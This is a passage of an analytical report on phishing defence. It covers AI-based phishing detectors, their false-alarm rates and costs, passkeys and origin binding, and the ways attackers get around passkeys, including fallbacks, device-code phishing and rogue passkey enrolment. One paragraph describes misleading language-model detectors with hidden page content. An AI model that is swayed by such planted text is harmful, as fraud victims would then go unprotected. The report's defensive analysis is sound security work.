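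Phishers may benefit more from AI that manages their sites than from AI that writes the pages. The large campaigns in *Sunrise to Sunset* already stayed ahead of blocklists by moving to new addresses. Software that checks whether a site is listed and then moves it would let less skilled phishers use this tactic, even if every page looked the same.

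## AI systems that look for phishing sites

A blocklist only protects against addresses that someone has already examined, so blocklists will have even less time to react if phishers use software to move their sites to new addresses. Defenders can automate too, using AI detectors that open unfamiliar pages and classify them.

In the Northmoor example, a detector would load northmoor-secure-login.top and identify the bank from the page's text and logo. A web search would give northmoorbank.com as that bank's address, which doesn't match. The detector could then enter an invented username and password, which a real bank would reject and a simple phishing page would accept. Finally, it would write up the evidence for a registrar or hosting company to check. None of these steps depends on styling fingerprints like those that Ji and colleagues found in AI-made pages, which may change with each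 new model.

### What detectors examine

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, sorts phishing detectors built on language models by what they examine: the email, the web address, the imitated brand or the page's HTML. Detectors that read only the address are fast, but many phishing addresses contain few signs of phishing. Brand-based detectors make the comparison described in the Northmoor example.

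Some systems also look for the login page. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) describes a system by Liu and colleagues that uses language models to identify the brand and predict whether a page asks for credentials. If the page doesn't, the system clicks through the site until it reaches one that does. This could catch phishing sites that put another step before the login. Pourmohamad and colleagues found in 2023 that Chrome blocked none of the test sites that did this.

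*CLASP* (2025) presents a detector with separate AI agents for the address, a screenshot and the HTML. If one agent flags the site, the system skips the rest, which reduces model fees. The detector's recall, the share of phishing sites it found, was more than 40% higher than that of commercial products. However, skipping agents would save little money in a live stream, where nearly all sites are legitimate and have to pass every agent. Because a single agent can trigger an alarm, three agents that each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate sites could together flag up to 3%.

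### Detectors inside the browser

In May 2025, Google added a language model, Gemini Nano, to the phishing models that Chrome already ran on the user's device. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, explain that Chrome runs the model only when a page does something typical of tech support scams, such as taking control of the keyboard. The model extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose, and Google Safe Browsing combines them with other information to decide whether the page is a scam. Chrome sends these signals only for people who have switched on Enhanced protection, but others benefit once Google adds the site to its blocklist.

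In October 2026, Google moved the check to a model on its servers and extended it to fake antivirus and browser-update scams. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* that the model assesses which brand a page represents, its purpose and how likely it is to be a scam. Chrome sends the page's text only if the site already shows strong signs of a scam. Because the text still comes from the user's browser, the move shouldn't make cloaking easier. The scams Google names use false alerts instead of fake logins, but checking the brand could help against both.

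Google says that Enhanced protection makes users ten times safer from phishing and other scams than standard protection does. Pogorelec notes that this figure compares the average number of warnings each group sees. It doesn't measure how many people lost money or passwords. It would rise if Enhanced protection gave more false alarms, or if the people who choose it visited riskier sites.

Microsoft Edge has a similar feature, Scareware blocker, which uses a model on the user's device to recognise full-screen scams by their appearance. *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) reports that it blocked new scams hours or days before they appeared on global blocklists. During the preview, each user report protected about 50 other people through Microsoft's SmartScreen blocklist.

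Microsoft also gives a rare estimate of how many people a scam reached before the blocklist responded. In one case, scammers posed as law enforcement, and 30% of the people they targeted had seen the page before the first user report arrived. When the same scam returned on a new site, SmartScreen began blocking it after it had reached 5% of its targets. In the model of a single phishing site, a fall in F(L) from 30% to 5% would greatly reduce a phisher's income. But this is one example chosen by Microsoft, which had already seen the scam before the second attack.

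### How ReDence investigates a site

Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) tested an AI detector, *ReDence*, on a live stream of new websites. It looks for many kinds of online scams, including fake shops, loans and investments, and credential phishing is one of the methods it finds.

The team first gave a language model with 27 billion parameters detailed instructions for investigating a site. The model could load pages, click and fill in forms, and search the web. It worked fairly well but slowly, taking a median of 3 minutes 19 seconds per site, and it spent 68% of its running time on decisions such as what to do next. In 72 cases it got stuck in a loop and never reached a conclusion.

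The researchers then used 1,746 of its successful investigations to train two models with 4 billion parameters each. One plans the investigation, interprets the findings and writes the report. The other only chooses from a list of options, such as which link to click, without writing out any reasoning. The system spends at most 120 seconds on each site.

In one test, ReDence examined a fake prize draw for a backpack. It recognised the retailer DICK'S Sporting Goods from its logo, as the page's text never named the company. The names of supposed past winners led nowhere when clicked, and the countdown reset after it reached zero. ReDence then completed the survey and followed the prize claim to a page that asked for credit card details. ScamFerret, an earlier detector that reads only text and code, missed the logo and judged the site harmless. It also dismissed the domain's registration date,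 May 2026, as in the future.

The main test used 1,551 scam sites that people had reported to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, and 1,500 honest sites from Curlie, a web directory.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Median seconds per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDence | 97% | 98% | 43.8 |
| The larger model that trained it | 83% | 81% | 194.0 |
| ScamFerret with GPT-4.1 | 84% | 81% | 88.5 |
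| BeyondPhish (predefined features) | 87% | 70% | 53.7 |
| URLNet (address only) | 35% | 19% | 1.2 |

URLNet did worse than chance, since about half of the test sites were scams. ReDence had an advantage over the other detectors because its training sites came from the same two sources as the test sites, the Better Business Bureau and Curlie. It did almost as well on the five of the twelve scam categories that were missing from its training data, but those sites came from the same two sources. ReDence may therefore have learned some differences between the two collections, as well as how scams differ from honest businesses.

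### Four weeks on the certificate stream

From 1 to 28 October 2026, ReDence processed 21.7 million names from the Certstream feed. It excluded parked domains and rechecked inaccessible ones for up to seven days, leaving 552,809 live sites. ReDence investigated all of these and flagged 4,054, of which the researchers judged 4,042 to be scams.

Two workstations together ran 24 investigations at a time. At the median of 43.8 seconds each, they could have examined about 47,000 sites a day, or 1.3 million over the four weeks, more than twice the number ReDence examined. The real capacity was probably lower, because slow sites pull the average time above the median. Even if every investigation had taken the full 120 seconds, the two machines would have finished about 480,000.

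To estimate how many scams ReDence missed, Kaur and colleagues checked a random 2,000 of the 548,755 sites it had classed as harmless and found one scam. If that rate held for all of them, ReDence missed about 274 scams and caught 94% of the scams it opened. Because this estimate rests on a single case, its 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 7 missed scams to about 1,500. The share caught could therefore be anywhere from 73% to nearly 100%.

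The true number may be higher still, because people miss scams too. In a separate exercise, two experienced analysts had up to two minutes to judge each of 60 scam sites, and they correctly agreed on only 37. If whoever checked the 2,000 sites overlooked half of the scams, the estimate would double. A cloaked phishing site might also have shown the researchers the same harmless page that it showed ReDence.

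Judging by other counts, ReDence probably detected only a small part of all phishing. It found only 934 credential phishing sites, whereas the Cybercrime Information Center counted 2.3 million maliciously registered phishing domains in a year, or about 190,000 a month. Differences in definitions and dates can't explain a 200-fold gap. One reason may be that ReDence covered only part of the stream. It processed about 775,000 names a day, while AlSabah and colleagues' monitor was handling 4.4 million in early 2021. It also missed sites whose phishers waited more than a week to upload a page, and sites covered by a free hosting platform's existing certificate. Cloaking probably hid others.

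### The missing false alarms

A detector's precision depends on the base rate, the share of phishing sites among the sites it examines. About half the sites in ReDence's main test were phishing sites. ReDence caught 1,520 of them and wrongly flagged 47 of the 1,500 legitimate sites, or about 3%, so 97% of its alarms were correct.

In the live run, fewer than one site in 100 was a scam. If ReDence had again flagged 3% of the honest sites, it would have raised about 17,000 false alarms alongside 4,042 correct ones, so only 19% of its alarms would have been right. Its alarms would have been less reliable than before only because honest sites were so much more common, since its accuracy on each kind of site would not have changed.

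Kaur and colleagues counted 12 false alarms, about one for every 46,000 legitimate sites. That rate is 1,400 times lower than in the laboratory test, which needs an explanation because detectors usually do worse outside the laboratory.

The test used honest businesses that resembled the scams, such as lenders for loan scams and shops for shopping scams, which made them unusually difficult to classify. ReDence's false alarms included 14 new shops with little business history, 10 regional financial firms with incomplete company details and 9 legitimate prize draws that used countdowns. Many new sites in the certificate stream are probably easier to classify, because they are blogs, company pages or half-finished projects that don't resemble scams.

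That can't be the whole explanation, however. If ReDence wrongly flagged 3% of the difficult honest sites in the live run, its 12 false alarms would mean that the run included only about 380 such sites. But ReDence found 793 fake shops in the "online purchase" category alone, and it is hard to believe that fake shops outnumbered honest shops, lenders, travel agents and prize draws combined.

The way the researchers checked the results may account for some of the rest. In the test, they labelled the sites before running ReDence on them, but in the live run, they judged each site after ReDence had flagged it. A new shop with few reviews and a recently registered domain would look suspicious to a person for the same reasons that ReDence would flag it, so both could make the same mistake. Some of the 4,042 sites counted as scams could therefore be honest businesses.

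Outside evidence supports many of ReDence's finds. When ReDence found the sites, 27.5% were already on at least one of four protection tools' lists. After a week, one tool listed 46.1%, though some of those later listings may reflect the researchers' own reports. Even if a quarter of the 4,042 sites were legitimate, precision would be about 75%, and the false alarm rate would be about one-seventeenth of the rate in the test. The easier mix of sites therefore probably explains much of the gap, and lenient checking could explain another part. The researchers could test this by having people judge a mix of flagged and unflagged sites without knowing ReDence's verdicts.

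### Base rates in a browser

The base rate is even lower for a browser maker, because people mostly visit honest sites. If a billion users each opened ten unfamiliar sites a day, a detector that wrongly flagged one honest site in a million would still show 10,000 false warnings every day.

Checking only pages that already look suspicious, as Chrome does, reduces false alarms. Suppose one page in 100,000 is a scam and the model wrongly flags 1% of honest pages. If it checked every page, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each scam. If a simple trigger first removed 99.9% of the honest pages and kept the scam, the model would check about 100 honest pages and raise one false alarm. But the model would miss any scam that avoided the trigger.

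Google has also made false alarms less disruptive. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) describes a milder warning that Chrome introduced in October 2026 for sites that resemble known scams but that Google is less sure about. Confirmed dangerous sites still get a full-page red screen. Google says the milder version lets it show more warnings safely, but it hasn't published the thresholds or said how the owner of an honest site could appeal. Microsoft lets Edge users report legitimate pages that Scareware blocker has stopped.

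### What existing protections caught

Kaur and colleagues used four protection tools to visit each scam site that ReDence found. They repeated the visits for seven days and recorded whether each site was still available. Chrome ran with Enhanced protection.

| Protection | All scams, at discovery | All scams, after seven days | Credential phishing, at discovery | Other scams, at discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
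| Chrome (Google Safe Browsing) | 16.3% | 33.0% | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Edge (Microsoft SmartScreen) | 15.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 9.7% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% | 49.9% | 11.2% |
| At least one of the four | 27.5% | not published | 61.2% | 17.4% |
| Site unavailable | 17.7% | 41.3% | 34.8% | 12.6% |

Norn Labs claims that Google had listed only 16% of phishing sites when Norn Labs scanned them. The comparable figure for Chrome is 44.1%, which covers only phishing sites. Chrome's 16.3% also includes other scams, such as fake shops, which may not steal a password at all, and it mostly shows that browser protections catch few of those other scams.

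The increase over seven days doesn't show how the tools perform unaided, because the researchers had reported every site to all four tools and to the hosting companies. The test visits may also have alerted Google, because Chrome with Enhanced protection on sends Google the address and a small sample of the page's content, according to Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome*.

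Even with reports, Chrome warned about only a third of the scams after a week. Its coverage of sites that impersonated banks and card companies was much better, rising from 44.1% to 69.8%. But the median delay was 29.5 hours, and many phishing sites disappear within six hours.

Kaur and colleagues classed 17.7% of the sites as already unavailable "at discovery", even though ReDence had only just investigated them. Either the first check came some time after discovery, which would make the initial coverage look better than it was, or some sites had started refusing the researchers' browsers. The team counted any error code as unavailable, so it couldn't tell a refusal from a takedown.

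### From one address to a whole campaign

ReDence judges each site separately, whereas PhishLumos (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) starts with one suspicious address and looks for others from the same campaign. The system is designed for pages that crawlers can't read. When a page is blocked or misleading, a coordinating agent sends other agents to look up the domain's history, its certificates and the other sites on the same server.

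PhishLumos then writes search rules that describe the campaign. For example, a rule might match every site that is on a certain network, appeared between two dates and shows an error page to scanners. The system proposes seven to ten rules, tests each on a sample of stored scans and keeps the best. When the researchers had it write a single rule without this testing, its median coverage of a campaign fell from 100% to 2.2%.

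Chiba and colleagues tested the system on 103 campaigns with 6,020 addresses, which analysts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's national computer security response team, had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. On average, the rules matched 93.0% of a campaign's known addresses. They also matched 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data, about 750 per campaign.

It is unclear how many of these new addresses were phishing sites. 80.5% were later flagged by at least one of VirusTotal's 90 or so scanners, but a flag from a single scanner is weak evidence. Chiba and colleagues interpret the remaining 15,000 as well-hidden phishing sites, but some could equally be honest sites that share a network with phishers. They found no very popular websites among the matches, but a rule based on a shared network is much more likely to match a small shop's site than a famous brand's.

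PhishLumos's precision figures also depend on a single error, a rule it wrongly produced for one of 1,000 legitimate sites. That error gives a precision of 94.7% for the 18 campaigns with readable pages and 98.8% for the 85 without, so the difference comes from the number of campaigns, not the system's accuracy. The legitimate sites were also corporate and popular ones, which are easier to recognise than the obscure sites a monitor would mostly encounter.

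The median lead time over JPCERT/CC's verification of an address was 192.8 hours, or about eight days. Analysts may verify a site long after its first victims arrive, so this lead is less impressive than it sounds. The figure must also be a reconstruction, because PhishLumos ran on a version of GPT-4.1 dated April 2025, and analysts had verified all the campaigns before then. Chiba and colleagues don't explain how they dated rules for past campaigns. Whether PhishLumos could produce rules in time during a live attack depends on when it receives the first address and how many related sites scanners have recorded by then.

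PhishLumos still shows an advantage that Bono's model describes, where a warning in one place helps detection elsewhere. An investigation took about a minute and cost about $0.25, or around a thirtieth of a cent per address when spread over 750 new addresses. Mail filters can then apply the rules without running a language model. A phisher could avoid this by using a different registrar, host and certificate pattern for every site, but that takes more effort than generating a different page.

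### How phishers can mislead a detector

Cloaking hinders detectors that read pages more than those that examine infrastructure. Automated scanners could not retrieve the phishing content for 77% of the addresses in the PhishLumos test. ChatPhishDetector, which uses a language model to read pages, caught 100% of the campaigns with readable pages but 34.1% of those with unreadable pages. For Phishpedia, which looks for logos, the figures were 83.3% and 1.2%. Some of the unreadable pages may not have been cloaked, since hosts could have removed them before the scan.

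Other sites hide the fraud behind steps that a detector can't complete. Of the 31 scams that ReDence missed in the main test, nine moved the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, and seven required an account that ReDence couldn't open with invented details. Six revealed the fraud only late in the checkout, five showed different content depending on the visitor's location, and four took payment on another site.

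Unlike cloaking, some of these steps drive away real victims, who have to complete them too. Phishers who want a password quickly can add fewer steps than investment scammers who spend weeks on each victim.

A detector based on a language model is also vulnerable because the attacker writes the text the model reads. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that content users don't notice could mislead even the best models, including on real phishing sites. It proposes checking the model's output and comparing sites with a list of trusted ones. Bawa and colleagues mention the same risk for Chrome. A detector that relies on several independent sources is harder to mislead, since a phisher controls the page but not the domain's registration date or the bank's real address.

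Phishers can also test their pages against any detector they can obtain. Kaur and colleagues plan to publish ReDence's code, which would let other defenders use it but also let a phisher test a page before sending out the link. A detector that runs on a company's own servers is harder to study this way, although a phisher can still open a test page in Chrome and see whether a warning appears.

### What it costs to look

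ReDence suggests that computing is now a small part of a defender's costs. If its two workstations cost $20,000 together and last three years, and electricity for the four-week run cost $150, the run would have cost about $660, or an eighth of a cent per live site. Because most sites are legitimate, ReDence examined 137 sites for each scam it found, which raises the cost to 16 cents per scam. For credential phishing alone, the cost would be about 71 cents per scam, which is less than the $2 or so that many phishers pay for a domain.

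The cost of checking sites depends heavily on the system's design. In the main test, ScamFerret with GPT-4.1 cost about $39 for 3,051 sites. At that rate, checking the sites in the live run would have cost around $7,000. Checking them with PhishLumos, at $0.25 per investigation, would have cost about $138,000, which is why its designers intend it for a small number of starting addresses.

A surge in phishing would add little to the work of inspecting sites. If AI had let scammers put up ten times as many phishing sites, ReDence would have had to examine about 589,000 sites instead of 553,000, an increase of under 7%, because most of the work goes into clearing honest sites. Its alarms would also be correct more often, because a larger share of the sites would be phishing.

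The human work is harder to scale. If a person spends two minutes checking each alarm and earns $30 an hour, each check costs $1. With ReDence's 12 false alarms, checking costs about $1 per confirmed scam, six times the cost of the machines. With the 17,000 false alarms projected from the test set, it would cost over $5, more than the phisher's domain costs. A defender's costs therefore depend more on the false alarm rate than on the price of running the model. Unlike the cost of inspection, the cost of confirming and reporting scams also grows in proportion to the number of scams.

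Written evidence could shorten that work. For scams that both ReDence and the analysts identified, ReDence recorded an average of seven relevant findings per scam, compared with the analysts' 2.8. Twelve hosting companies gave feedback on 104 of its reports and said the evidence helped them check the cases faster.

But other organisations still have to act on the reports. Of the 71 providers that Kaur and colleagues contacted, 26 confirmed that the reports had contributed to the removal of 583 sites, 18 only acknowledged them, and 27 did not reply.

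## Logins that a fake site cannot steal

Detection has to succeed for every new phishing site, and someone then has to block or remove the site before victims arrive. Passkeys would protect customers even on sites that nobody has found, because they give a fake site nothing it can reuse. A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key, stored on the user's device or in an account that syncs across devices. It works only on the web address for which the user created it, a property called origin binding.

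*Web Authentication* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is the latest version of WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys.

### A passkey login, step by step

Suppose a customer creates a passkey on Northmoor Bank's real site, northmoorbank.com. Her phone generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which can sign data, and sends the bank the public key, which can only check signatures. It also records that the passkey belongs to northmoorbank.com. A thief who copied the bank's database would find only public keys, which cannot log anyone in.

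When she next logs in, six things happen:

1. The bank's server sends a challenge, a string of random bytes that it uses only once. The standard's sample code uses 32 bytes and gives the user five minutes to respond.
2. The bank's page asks the browser for a passkey belonging to northmoorbank.com. The browser goes ahead only if the page is on that domain or one of its subdomains.
3. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the page's origin, the first part of its web address (https://northmoorbank.com). It takes the origin from its own navigation, and WorkOS, a company that sells login software, notes that code on the page cannot override it.
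4. The phone finds the passkey for that domain and asks the customer for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The phone checks this itself, so the bank never receives the fingerprint.
5. The phone uses the private key to sign a hash of the browser's record, together with data of its own that includes a hash of the bank's domain.
6. The server checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the origin and domain are its own.

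### The same customer on a lookalike domain

Now suppose she follows a phishing link to northmoor-secure-login.top, a perfect copy of the bank's page. If the page requests her Northmoor passkey, the browser stops at step 2 because the domain is wrong. The standard lets a company share one passkey across several domains, but the company has to list the other domains on its real site, and the phisher can't edit that list. If the page instead requests a passkey for its own domain, her phone has none. The phisher could persuade her to create one, but the bank wouldn't have the matching public key, so the passkey wouldn't open her account.

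The phisher would still fail if a faulty browser skipped the check. A relay kit could fetch a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it on, and the phone might sign it. But the signed record would contain the fake site's address, so the bank would reject it. If the phisher changed the address to the bank's, the record's hash would change and the signature would no longer match. The phisher could not save the signature for later either, because the next login has a new challenge.

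None of these checks depends on how the page looks, so a page that Ji and colleagues' raters scored 5 out of 5 would capture no more of a passkey than one they scored 1.

Origin binding relies on the browser, the device and the web's certificates. An attacker who took control of northmoorbank.com itself would have the right address. Malware on the customer's device is another danger. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated how malware could abuse passkeys synced through Google's password manager. Both kinds of attack require more than a convincing page and a link.

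### What a relay kit gets from other logins

A password is the same wherever the customer types it, so a phisher who captures it on a fake site can use it on the real one. A phisher can also use a code sent by text message or shown in an authenticator app. These codes expire quickly, but a relay kit passes them to the real site within seconds.

With app approvals, the customer types nothing reusable and only taps a prompt on her phone. But the prompt is for a login that the phisher has just started, and when she approves it, thinking it is hers, the phisher is logged in. Some apps ask her to enter a number from the login screen to make sure she is looking at the right one, but a fake page can show her that number, and the phisher still gets in.

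Criminals use relays on a large scale. In April 2026, emails about supposed breaches of workplace rules targeted more than 35,000 users at 13,000 organisations in three days, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft (2026) reported the campaign and described how the attackers used a relay to get past multi-factor logins, but it did not say how many accounts they took over. ThaiCERT's *BigBear 2.0 Phishing Service Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA to Impersonate Account Access* (2026) reports that investigators found 5,137 stolen records from another relay service, many of them session cookies captured after the victim had completed a multi-factor login. Abdullahi's *Fake AI Marketing Sites Put a Browser Inside Your Browser* (2026) describes sites that imitate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to steal advertising accounts and their login codes.

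### Early use at Google and Cloudflare

Companies tested origin binding on their own staff before the word "passkey" was common. Google moved its employees to security keys, small physical devices that use the same kind of check, and later said it knew of no employee work accounts taken over by phishers since the switch. Its 2019 study of protections against account hijacking found that security keys stopped phishing more reliably than text-message codes.

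Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, reported that some of its employees typed their passwords into a fake login page in 2022. The attackers still could not get in because every login also required a security key. The incident is strong evidence for security keys because they stopped the attack even after employees had been fooled.

Both companies were reporting on their own security. They could also give every employee a key and refuse any other way of logging in. That would be much harder for a bank with millions of customers, some of whom have old phones or lose their phones.

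### Offered, enrolled and required

Adoption figures come mostly from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys. Its 2025 index pools data from member companies, including Google and Microsoft. The index and later surveys can be used to roughly compare how many accounts or organisations have reached each stage of adoption.

| Stage | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Account can have a passkey | 93% of accounts | FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) |
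| Account has a passkey | 36% of accounts | same |
| User logs in with a passkey | 26% of sign-ins | same |
| Organisation has deployed passkeys at scale | 13% of organisations | Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* |
| Organisation is fully passwordless | 28% of organisations | FIDO Alliance (2026) |

None of these figures gives the share of accounts on which a passkey is the only way to log in. That share matters most against phishing, because a phisher can ignore the passkey on an account that still accepts a password and a code. The 28% is the closest, but "passwordless" can include app approvals, which a relay kit can exploit. It also seems inconsistent with the 13% from a separate survey, which suggests that the two surveys used different questions.

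Surveys of people give higher numbers. In the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 75% of respondents said they had enabled a passkey on at least one account, and 49% said they used passkeys regularly when available. This is compatible with the 36% in the index, because a person with one passkey may have dozens of accounts without one. The respondents were 11,000 adults in ten countries who regularly log in to online services and took the survey online, so the sample probably leaves out many of the people least likely to use passkeys. The same page reports that 68% of large organisations were "deploying, piloting, or rolling out" passkeys for staff.

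Passkey use nevertheless appears to be growing fast. The FIDO Alliance estimated that about 3 billion passkeys were in use in October 2025, according to *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO* (Harris, 2025), and 5 billion in May 2026. If the two estimates are comparable, the number rose by two-thirds in seven months.

Convenience may explain some of that growth. The FIDO Alliance reports that 93% of passkey sign-ins in its index succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods, and that passkey sign-ins took an average of 8.5 seconds, compared with 31.2. The passkey success rate is therefore about one and a half times the rate for other methods, not double as stated in Harris's title. People who set up passkeys may also be more practised at logging in, so passkeys may not account for the whole difference. Still, most security measures make logging in slower,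 so companies have an unusual commercial reason to adopt passkeys.

For now, far too few accounts are protected from phishing to make it unprofitable. In the earlier model of a single phishing site, a $2 site would make money until about 87% of accounts could not be phished.

### Fallbacks and the attacker's own passkey

In most of the attacks that researchers have described, criminals avoided the passkey instead of trying to break it. The simplest way is to send the victim to a weaker login method, which services keep for people who have lost a phone or are using somebody else's computer. A fake page can ask for a password and code without mentioning a passkey.

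A phishing toolkit called iAuthFlow v2 does this and then gives the attacker lasting access. Abnormal AI, an email security company, reports in *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) that criminals can buy the toolkit on a Russian-language forum from $10,000. In the seller's demonstration, the target's Google test account already had a passkey. Google offered it as an option, but the target typed a code from an authenticator app instead, and the toolkit relayed the code. The login therefore never used the passkey's origin binding.

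Six seconds after the login, the toolkit had added a new passkey, controlled by the attacker, to the account. The account's owner then changed the password, which is the usual advice after a break-in. This ended the stolen session, but the attacker got back into the mailbox with the new passkey. The passkey worked as the standard intends, on Google's real site and for whoever held the private key, which in this case was the attacker.

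Abnormal AI relied on the seller's posts and videos and did not reproduce the attack. The seller has a reason to exaggerate, and Google may ask for further proof of identity before it accepts a new passkey, so it is unclear how often the toolkit would work on real accounts. Lasting access is plausible, however, because a passkey stays on an account until somebody deletes it. At the model's illustrative $20 per account, a buyer would have to take over 500 accounts to recover the $10,000 price, so the toolkit probably has a narrow market and makes more sense against valuable business mailboxes.

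### Device-code phishing

Some devices, such as smart televisions and printers, have no convenient way to type a password, so they show a short code instead. The user enters it on another device, such as a phone, and logs in there. In device-code phishing, the attacker starts such a login and sends the code to the victim, usually with a story about a shared document or an expiring password. When victims enter the code on Microsoft's real page and complete the login, they sign in the attacker's device.

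A passkey does not help here because the victim is on the genuine site, so origin binding works correctly and the login succeeds. The browser can confirm which site the victim is on, but not who started the login. According to Microsoft, a victim who is already signed in may only have to paste the code and confirm.

EvilTokens, the service that has done most to spread this attack, appeared in early 2026. The security company Sekoia published the first analysis in March, according to the research group Cisco Talos. Older versions of the attack often failed because codes expire after 15 minutes and victims opened the email too late. EvilTokens generates the code only when the victim opens the link. Its users also have AI search the stolen mailboxes for discussions of wire transfers, according to Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device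 Code Phishing* describes a wave that began on 2 March, in which attackers targeted 344 organisations in five countries and no two messages were identical.

Huntress observed a 1,380% rise in device-code phishing in four months compared with the previous six. If that compares totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold rather than 15-fold. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026) reports a 37-fold increase for 2026 and counts at least 11 kits that offer the technique. Such large increases are easier to reach from a low starting point, and Microsoft wrote that in the first quarter of 2026 device-code phishing was not yet on the scale of the other trends it was tracking.

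The surge in device-code phishing is not good evidence that passkeys are pushing phishers into new methods. Device-code phishing gets past text codes and app approvals just as well, and most accounts still rely on those, so criminals would have a reason to use it even if passkeys didn't exist.

### Calls about a new passkey

Attackers now use the arrival of passkeys as a pretext for phishing. Microsoft (2026) has tracked break-ins since May 2026 that often begin with a call or message to an employee's personal phone. The attacker claims to be from the company's IT helpdesk, says the employee must update a passkey immediately, and provides a link to an imitation of Microsoft's login page. The goal is usually to lead the employee into a relay or device-code login, not to create a passkey.

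These attackers buy general-purpose domains with words such as "passkey" in them and put the target company's name in front as a subdomain. The sites often go live within hours of registration, which leaves little time for early warnings from certificate logs. If an employee opens the link on a personal phone, the company's computers have no record of it, so her memory of the call may be the only evidence of how the break-in started.

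*Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, an Okta report (Bordjiba, 2026), describes a phishing kit whose operator watches the victim's progress during a phone call and chooses which page she sees next. At the end, the kit shows a fake passkey setup and asks her to save a "recovery key" of random words, which has no function in Microsoft's system. Bordjiba thinks this keeps her busy while the attacker adds a passkey to her real account. When Microsoft sends its usual email about the new passkey, she would assume it was about the one she thought she had just set up.

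That last part is an inference from the kit's code, because Okta did not directly observe Microsoft accounts being compromised. The timing helps attackers, because Microsoft's customers have been able to prompt their staff to set up passkeys since May 2026. Employees therefore have reason to expect such requests but little experience of what a genuine one looks like. This advantage should shrink as passkeys become familiar.

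### Stolen sessions and account recovery

Origin binding protects the login but not the session cookie, which the site issues afterwards. A relay kit can't get a cookie through a passkey login because that login fails, but malware on the user's computer can copy the cookie after a successful one. iTnews' *New account hijacking defences for Google Workspace and Chrome* describes a trial version of a Google defence against cookie theft, launched alongside wider passkey support. Microsoft found that some access tokens kept working for up to an hour after a company had revoked a stolen session, and it recommends temporarily disabling the account.

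Account recovery is harder to fix because every service needs it. If a Northmoor customer loses her only phone, the bank has to let her back in. If it does so with a password and a text code, a phisher can ask her for both and then pose as her to the bank, so the passkey has added little. In a company, an attacker can phone the helpdesk posing as an employee who needs a reset. Origin binding doesn't stop either attack.

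Most of these gaps have a known fix, at least for accounts that a company manages. The settings below draw on advice from Microsoft and Abnormal AI.

| Attack | What happened to origin binding | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a password and code | Never used | Accept only passkeys or security keys. In Google Workspace, the "Only security key" setting does this |
| Device-code phishing | Worked, but could not identify who started the login | Block device-code logins except where a device needs them |
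| Attacker adds a passkey | Never used by the victim, then worked for the attacker | Require an existing passkey and a company-managed device to add a login method. After a break-in, delete unknown passkeys |
| Fake passkey calls | Never used | The same rules, plus a trusted channel for checking whether the helpdesk really called |
| Stolen session | Had already done its work | Allow sensitive applications only on managed devices, and revoke sessions quickly |
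| Account recovery | Never used | Verify identity strictly before any reset, and send an alert for every reset |

If adding a login method requires a passkey, a new employee needs some other way to get the first one. The WebAuthn standard describes an employer who mails a security key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately. This is practical for staff, but expensive for a bank with millions of customers. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) also recommends restricting device-code logins, which causes little disruption where nobody uses them.

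Consumers have fewer options. Google's Advanced Protection Program requires a passkey or security key but is intended for people at high risk. A bank's customers can only use the settings the bank provides.

### Fraud that needs no login

Only 23.1% of the scams that ReDence found on the certificate stream sought login credentials, and passkeys do little against most of the rest. Anyone who has a card number can use it, so a fake page that asks for one to release a parcel doesn't need the victim to log in. Victims of fake shops and fraudulent investment schemes send their money willingly. A bank could require a passkey to approve each payment, which would make stolen card numbers less useful, but a deceived customer would approve the payment.

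The same applies to companies that pay false invoices. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails between 3 and 5 August 2026. The senders posed as each company's chief executive and told the accounts department to pay for a software subscription, with a forged email thread and an invoice included in the message. Microsoft found signs that the criminals had used generative AI to write the templates and tailor the messages. An employee who fell for this would log in to the company's real bank, perhaps with a passkey, and send the money to the criminals.

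One automated campaign of this kind reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours in the second quarter of 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attacks of this general type in the first quarter, although most were crude opening messages. Neither figure measures how many companies paid, so the financial losses remain unclear.

### Whether passkeys change the balance more than detection

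The main argument for passkeys is that they leave phishers no login to steal, while faster detection only shortens the time they have to steal one. If an account accepts only passkeys, it doesn't matter whether a blocklist lists the fake site in five minutes or five days, or whether an AI model wrote the page or a thousand versions of it. AI has most clearly helped phishers by making their pages better and cheaper, which doesn't help them against a passkey.

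Passkeys also avoid the false alarms that limit detectors, because a browser handling a passkey only compares two addresses. With passkeys, defenders' costs grow with the number of accounts, not the number of fake sites. But some customers will lock themselves out, and helping them back in costs money and creates the recovery problem.

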